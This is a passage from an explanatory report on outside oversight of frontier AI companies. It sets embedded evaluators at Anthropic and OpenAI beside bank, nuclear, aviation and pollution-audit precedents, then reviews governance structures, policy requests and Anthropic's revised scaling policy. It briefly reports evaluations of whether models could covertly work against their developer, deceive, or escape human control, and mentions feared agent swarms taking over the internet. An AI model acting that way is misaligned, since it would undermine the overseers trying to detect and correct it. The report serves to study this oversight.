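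The New York Fed hired more specialists after the report. One of them, Carmen Segarra, joined in 2011 and worked on Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superior pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed fired her after seven months. It denied that the finding was the reason, and a court threw out her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded many meetings, and the conversations that journalists published in 2014 were much like what Beim's report had described.

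Silicon Valley Bank, a more recent example, had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Examiners had seen many of the problems, but the Federal Reserve was slow to use its power to force changes.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. This is a closer precedent for what Amodei promised than banking is, because the commission's rules require a plant to give a resident inspector "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The plant's owner must provide a free office, and the owner's staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Plant owners pay fees to the commission, which employs the inspectors. The commission moves them to another site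 after at most seven years and publishes most of their reports.

The resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant missed the hole that acid was eating in the reactor's lid. In November 2001, other staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected cracks in the lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year. The owner objected to the cost, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002, a few weeks before workers found the hole. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money. The NRC later fined the owner $5.45 million, its largest fine up to then.

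### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that every new aircraft design is safe, and it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work. Under the older system, the FAA appointed these employees and they reported directly to it. In 2009 it moved Boeing to a new system in which Boeing chose them and they reported to Boeing managers. About 1,500 Boeing employees worked under this system, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

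The FAA certified the 737 MAX, an updated version of Boeing's best-selling airliner, under this arrangement in 2017. It at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The plane had new software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. In 2016 Boeing made the software much more powerful, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

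The House Transportation Committee's final report (2020) found several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of a danger but did not tell the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had a commercial reason to play the software down, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents who acted for the FAA said they perceived potential undue pressure.

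There are serious arguments for letting manufacturers' employees do some of the FAA's certification work. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that it would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew more about its aircraft than any official could, and airliners certified with their help had become very safe. Congress kept delegation in its 2020 reform, but required the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and barred their managers from interfering.

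### The Gujarat experiment

None of these cases can show what would have happened if someone else had chosen or paid the inspectors. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this in an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

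Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Some auditors charged less than proper measurements would have cost, which suggests that those plants were paying for a passing report rather than an accurate one.

The researchers took 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and picked about half of them at random for a new system, which ran for two years:

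- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, set high enough to cover a real audit.
- Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeated measurements earned more.

The old system, in which plants chose their own auditors, hid most violations. Auditors reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 percent did. The auditors' reported readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied.

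Plants in the new system also later polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on an index of air and water pollutants. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because they faced the greatest risk from the regulator once it received accurate reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported truthfully when the pool paid them and falsely when the plants did, so their honesty depended more on the arrangement than on their character. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

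### METR at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models, had reviewed Anthropic's work before the September pledge, under terms that gave Anthropic much more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on a document that Anthropic had written, much as FAA officials often worked from Boeing's paperwork. Anthropic could have blocked the review altogether, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed several developers, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

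Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) set out new terms for evaluators' access and publishing. Six staff from the evaluator METR now have employee-like access, and Anthropic gives them equipment, a workspace and use of its internal tools. METR publishes the results, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto publication. Two other evaluators, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

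Anthropic doesn't pay METR. METR says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office, and that it refuses gifts made by or at the direction of frontier developers' employees. It does use large amounts of free model access from the companies it studies. According to METR's *Updates* page, donors promised it about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so money is not an obvious weakness.

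Permission to stay is a more obvious one, because METR was at Anthropic by invitation. A bank can't decline an examination, but an earlier case suggests that an AI company can. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

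OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge on September 12, also promising "employee-like access". The program that followed, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16, is narrower. It has four assessors, each with a separate task:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
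- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behavior.
- Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some.

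Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list any requests OpenAI refused.

OpenAI sees the report first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the removals affected its conclusions, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a large gap, since those models can be the most capable and the public has no other way to test them. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings and hears disputes. Transluce says its access is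 not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo's terms are similar on redactions, and they rule out removing a finding simply because it is unfavorable. But according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI. Overall, he welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but he thinks it does not fulfill Altman's pledge.

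In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter an engineer who wanted to report something quietly. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this kind of evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

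### After a bad finding

The first test came at Anthropic, which told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a figure tied to a warning threshold in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the same report called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

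On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider with only Anthropic's published report could not have learned this, so METR's access was useful. METR could also say where redactions affected its conclusions. In a companion report on the speed-up, Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

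The finding carried no penalty, and METR had no power to order anything. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK office, refused on December 4, writing that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

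Bank examiners also keep most of their findings from the public, often for good reasons, but the government has all of them. Anthropic, by contrast, decides for itself whether any legislature sees the evidence.

### Karpf's objection and the companies' reply

The communications scholar Dave Karpf made the main objection to Amodei's precedent within days. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that bank supervisors are in banks only because the government requires it, and that this kind of monitoring doesn't work without the threat of heavy fines. He adds that evaluators would sit beside engineers earning several times as much and would end up applying for the engineers' jobs. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop.

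The comparison with Enron fits METR badly, because Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, while METR takes no money from Anthropic. Karpf's point about jobs is stronger, but it applies to government examiners too, as the Riggs Bank case showed. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The bank examiners' record only partly supports the main objection. Serious oversight requires penalties, but they don't guarantee it, since the supervisors Beim studied had every legal power and still deferred to the banks.

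Amodei replies that voluntary access is a first step. His September essay called on governments to require the same of other developers, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a future law. Transluce, one of the assessors, says embedded work can't replace other forms of oversight. METR, another assessor, said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight.

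Evaluators also have a harder job than auditors in Gujarat, who could measure chimney emissions and compare them with a legal limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity while working at METR, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "auditing" is premature because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Without such methods, a second team can't easily repeat an evaluator's work and catch mistakes or results skewed to favor the company.

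A law requiring AI companies to let evaluators work inside them would address Karpf's objection about penalties, but it would also have to settle who chooses and pays the evaluators. Gujarat's audits had been compulsory for more than a decade, and the regulator could close a plant, but the reports were mostly false until the plants stopped choosing and paying the auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do not pay their evaluators, but both still choose them.

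## What do frontier AI developers say sets them apart, and what do they ask of the law?

METR and the other outside evaluators are inside Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. Both companies explain such choices by their missions, and they cite their legal structures as proof that the missions will survive the pressure to make money. The other leading American frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, say much less about this. The developers also ask lawmakers for very different things. Anthropic's chief executive wants an agency that could stop a company from training a model, while OpenAI and Google have asked Washington to override state AI laws.

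### OpenAI's charter and its 2025 letter

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Its goal was to make sure artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, and it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

In the charter, OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. It feared that developers racing to finish AGI would have no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Few companies would make such a promise, and OpenAI could lose most of its business by keeping it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is to AGI, so outsiders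 would struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the promise.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. The nonprofit would get anything above that.

Sam Altman announced the end of that limit in May 2025, in a letter to employees that OpenAI (2025) published. The letter began, "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be." Altman wrote that the nonprofit would keep control of the company and that both would have the same mission. Some people around OpenAI had thought in its early days that only a trusted few should have AI. Altman wanted everyone to have it, and expected the good uses to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of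 dollars, so OpenAI needed a structure that could raise the money.

This is an appeal to character and includes no request to any government. In the same letter, Altman announced changes that would make OpenAI more like other companies. He wrote that the profit cap had made sense when one AGI project might dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". According to Fortune (2025), he said this would make it easier to pursue mergers "and other normal things companies would do".

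That left the nonprofit's control as the main thing that set OpenAI apart, and OpenAI had not kept it entirely by choice. In December 2024 it had proposed giving the nonprofit shares in the company but no control. It dropped that plan after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities under ordinary state law. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, said that the nonprofit's control had already failed to uphold the mission, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025).

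### Anthropic's race to the top

A group that had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and has had to explain ever since why people who think AI is dangerous would build it. Amodei gave the fullest answer in the November essay, where he argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, so a careful company at the frontier can reduce the risk from its competitors' models as well as its own. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

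Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help outsiders judge the whole industry. Amodei gives the most detail on how hiring influences other companies. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

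There is some evidence for this. Altman matched Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators almost at once, although OpenAI's program was narrower than the pledge. The hiring evidence is harder to interpret because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, whether or not those practices were the deciding factor for them.

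Amodei admits that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. The net effect depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose three developers each have a 2 percent chance of a serious accident in any year, or 6 accidents per century on average. A careful fourth developer with a 1 percent chance adds one more per century. If its example lowers the others' risk to 1.5 percent, the total falls to 5.5. If the added competition also makes them hurry, so that their risk falls only to 1.8 percent, the total is 6.4, which is more than the 6 expected without the careful company.

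Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, in which case getting other developers to adopt them doesn't make up for speeding everyone up. Amodei replies that Anthropic's record shows that the strategy works, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind says that its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Its leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, so DeepMind remains part of an ordinary listed company. Google had already made its own claim to be exceptional when it sold shares in 2004, with a prospectus that featured the motto "Don't Be Evil". Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, notes that the motto was not legally binding.

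Mark Zuckerberg sets Meta apart mostly by its product. He wrote in 2025 that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone (superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people), unlike companies that want to direct it centrally toward automating work. Elon Musk says xAI exists to understand the universe. He has argued that an AI devoted to finding the truth would want to preserve humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them.

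None of these three cites its corporate structure as a reason to trust it. Altman's letter listed xAI among the public benefit corporations, but xAI had given up that status in 2024. Meta has come closest to making no special claim, since it presents itself as a company with a better plan for the product.

### What the legal structures can compel

Delaware law gives the directors of a public benefit corporation a great deal of freedom in balancing its purpose against profit. It accepts their decision if they are informed, have no personal stake in it, and choose something that a person of sound judgment could approve. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that its directors would have broken their duty by refusing it, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused,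 but would not have had to.

Both companies have added a stronger check, which at OpenAI is the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation has appointed all the company's directors since October 2025 and can replace them at any time. But the people who held this power at the start were mostly supervising themselves, because seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI said the overlap avoided "fragmented governance", and that a second Foundation director would leave the company's board within a year.

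The Foundation also owned 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI argues that this arrangement gives a charity more money to spend on the public as the company grows. The arrangement also gives the Foundation a financial reason to dislike any safety measure that slows growth.

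Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no such reason, because its trustees hold a single share that carries votes but no money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, describes a trust that can generally elect a majority of the board. Ortutay explains how this works for a board of seven:

- The trust elects three directors by itself.
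- The other shareholders elect three, and the founders hold a majority of those shareholders' votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

If the trustees wanted to stop the release of a model and the executives didn't, the trustees would have to replace directors, because they have no vote on releases. Even if their three directors agreed with them, they would need one more vote, and they could not change the seventh director without the founders' committee. The founders, in turn, can't remove the trust's three directors or choose the seventh themselves. Gadinis thinks the trust has limited power to hold Anthropic to its mission.

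The seven founders hold another special share through a jointly owned company, and it carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They could give away 98 percent of those shares and still control the vote with about 0.2 percent of the company. At Google and Facebook, the founders' extra votes were attached to the shares they owned, so selling shares weakened their control.

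The founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. If most of them can't agree on a vote, the special share follows the split among public shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust would then run the company, but that until then the founders and employees can together overrule it.

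The case for this arrangement is that investors can't force Anthropic to drop a safety measure that costs them money. The trustees have nothing to gain from profit, and the founders have promised to give away most of their own. But the structure protects the mission much better from investors than from the founders. How well it works also depends on who the trustees are. In October they were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist, and the fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz sees the group as suited to good governance rather than focused on AI safety.

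### What Anthropic told investors about mission and profit

Anthropic told investors that its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and that it must also consider the people its conduct affects. It also told buyers of its public shares that they will generally be unable to affect the outcome of any shareholder vote, so a buyer who thinks Anthropic is spending too much on safety can sell the shares but generally can't vote the directors out.

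This is unusually frank, but it doesn't settle how much profit Anthropic would sacrifice. Mowshowitz, who read the whole filing, thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. He found that it played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Anthropic's core plan is for AI to do more and more of the work of building better AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and it told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. It also would not slow down alone. Apart from embedded evaluators, its proposals for pacing AI development applied to the whole industry.

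This is consistent with Amodei's essays, since a limit that binds every competitor puts Anthropic at much less of a disadvantage than one it keeps alone. A month after the filing, Anthropic went slightly further. On November 30 it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. It is also delaying the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January.

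Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's commitment will come when the public benefit becomes costly. OpenAI has put off a similar test. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Altman said in September that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

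### Requests that add duties

Anthropic did not always want binding rules. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first objected, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", adding that "we are not certain of this", according to the AI Now Institute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explains Anthropic's hesitation by saying that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so a law might have imposed useless work and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy, and warns that rules that hardly matter could take up 95 percent of a company's compliance effort. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures.

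By June, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for more. The model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A qualified outside body would have to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks:

- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological weapons;
- loss of human control over the AI;
- automated research that could make the other three worse.

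Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on these four grounds and with safeguards against political favoritism. The tester could be a public agency or a private organization that the government licenses and inspects. Amodei didn't say who would choose or pay a private tester. In Gujarat, the honesty of pollution audits depended on who chose and paid the auditors.

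This request would add special rules to the law Anthropic already faces. In the same essay, Amodei also asks for faster approval of new drugs. He expects AI to produce a flood of them, and worries more about regulators delaying them than about regulators missing a danger. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, could accept AI simulations in place of some experiments. Anthropic sells AI to drug companies, so faster approval would help its customers.

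In September Amodei set out a three-step plan to slow the development of AI capabilities. The first step was to embed evaluators, which Anthropic did without waiting for a law. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so it did not cover oversight of the companies themselves.

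The November essay turned this plan into five principles for a law. Besides accepting embedded evaluators, developers would have to assess the risks of models they use only internally. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test the models, and the government could block a model's training as well as its release. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that no company could pass without matching safeguards. In *AI*, a newsletter for technology investors, Parekh (2026) calls this combination close to a license to train.

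The remaining principle is a speed limit, under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. If AI could build each new model in 30 days, a company with no waiting period could produce about 12 generations a year. A 90-day wait would cut that to 3, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would cut it to about 8. Anthropic's own limit is much looser than the one it asks for, although Parekh notes that the 14-day wait is already in force.

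Amodei would leave the rest of the law in place. He thinks federal rules should mostly set a minimum, with states free to go further. Companies would still have to pay for harm they cause through carelessness, and he says "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability".

OpenAI had called for international standards in September, and it published a proposal hours after Amodei's November essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ask for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI developers to agree on these limits and show that their safeguards work before each step up in capability. An agreement like this could take effect faster than a law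 and include foreign developers. But Parekh points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify a government role, a waiting period or any enforcement. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

### Requests that remove or replace law

Part of Amodei's second step would probably be illegal today, because an agreement among AI companies to delay better models could count as collusion under antitrust law. A safety motive might not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

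Amodei therefore asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within days, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's combined company), alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs built their case from the companies' public statements.

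The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead has made the best case for some relief from antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when the public would clearly benefit. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) adds that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Critics such as Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse. The request is a claim of exemption, the only one in Amodei's program that would loosen the law for Anthropic itself, and it resembles the railroads' wish for legal pools. If a statute set the pace of development directly, most of the waiver would be unnecessary, because the companies would be following a government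 rule rather than an agreement among themselves.

Preemption would remove far more law. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google each asked the White House to have federal policy override state AI laws. They argued that developers sell the same model in every state, so conflicting state rules would slow down the whole country, and that the federal government is better placed to judge threats to national security. OpenAI suggested that in return companies could voluntarily work with a federal office. That summer the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Amodei had publicly opposed the ban because it included no federal rules to replace the state ones. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws anyway.

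A request for preemption is a claim of exemption if no federal standard replaces state law, and a request for special rules if one does. The public could gain or lose from those rules, depending on how strict they are. Mowshowitz says newer proposals at least offer something in return, but would still leave states free to regulate the most capable models.

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint promise that fits neither kind of request. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence,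 Safety Promises*. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". The accord refers vaguely to future laws, and the White House has considered making it binding.

| Proposal | Form of claim | Effect on existing law |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing (Amodei, June 2026) | Request for special rules | Adds duties |
| Antitrust waiver (Amodei, September 2026) | Claim of exemption | Removes part of antitrust law |
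| White House accord (six companies, September 2026) | Appeal to character | None |
| Five principles (Amodei, November 2026) | Request for special rules | Adds duties; state law and liability remain |
| Limits on superintelligence (OpenAI, November 2026) | Request for special rules, with no regulator named | None until someone enforces them |
| Preemption of state laws (OpenAI and Google, 2025) | Claim of exemption or request for special rules, depending on the federal law | Replaces state law |

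### Companies that warn about their own product

Railroads, electric companies and social media firms generally told the public that their products were good for it. Amodei compares today's models to airplanes and says later ones may be more like the material in nuclear weapons. In the September essay, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic refers in its filing to "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

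The filing is the weakest evidence that Anthropic means what it says. Anthropic had to disclose its risks to sell shares, and a company is harder to sue over a danger it has disclosed. Warning that a product could change history may also make the product sound valuable. Amodei's essays are stronger evidence because no law required him to write them and he asked for rules that would bind Anthropic.

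There are partial precedents for a company warning about its own product. The biologists who paused recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were warning about their own invention, but they had nothing to sell. Reactor manufacturers in the 1950s did, and they used the danger of an accident to argue for a limit on what they would owe the victims. Amodei uses the danger of AI to argue for more regulation and wants full liability to remain, which departs from how industries have usually used claims to be unique.

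But he also uses the danger to explain why Anthropic should be at the frontier, and that part of his argument still depends on trust. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would decide for itself whether that point had come, just as OpenAI would decide when its promise to help a rival applied. If Anthropic's founders and trustees disagreed, the trustees could count on three of the seven board seats.

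## Have frontier AI developers kept the limits they set themselves?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would give up their place in the AI race if safety required it, and neither has yet done so. Since 2023 the leading developers have also made more specific promises, several of which have become hard to keep.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The policy sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Models of the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If its safeguards fell behind its models, Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay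 the deployment of new models". It added in a footnote that danger from other companies' models did not make danger from its own acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, called the pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said the company was adopting it unilaterally. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies for the research group GovAI, point out that the policy always had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it, again in a footnote, to let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic let people keep believing the pledge was binding.

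Anthropic kept part of the policy. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for some models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. These safeguards took a lot of work, and without the policy Anthropic might have built them later or not at all. But eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard it was about to meet to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In the policy's version history, Anthropic describes this as a minor revision and admits some small lapses in the first year, such as finishing a round of tests three days late.

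Anthropic did worse with its higher safety levels. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but in February 2026 it still described its higher levels as "largely undefined". One threshold in the old policy was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that its newest model had not crossed this threshold, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. It had, however, published a report on the new model's sabotage risk, even though it had judged that the threshold did not require one.

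The higher threshold was part of a complete rewrite. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, most of the stronger safeguards became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations:

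- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk. Anthropic then waits until its own safeguards are as good.

In a close race with one careless competitor, neither applies. Anthropic considered that situation likely enough to prepare for.

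Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly, in a political climate that had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could put the strongest safeguards in place. The company cited the research organization RAND, which had called the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *Time* unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

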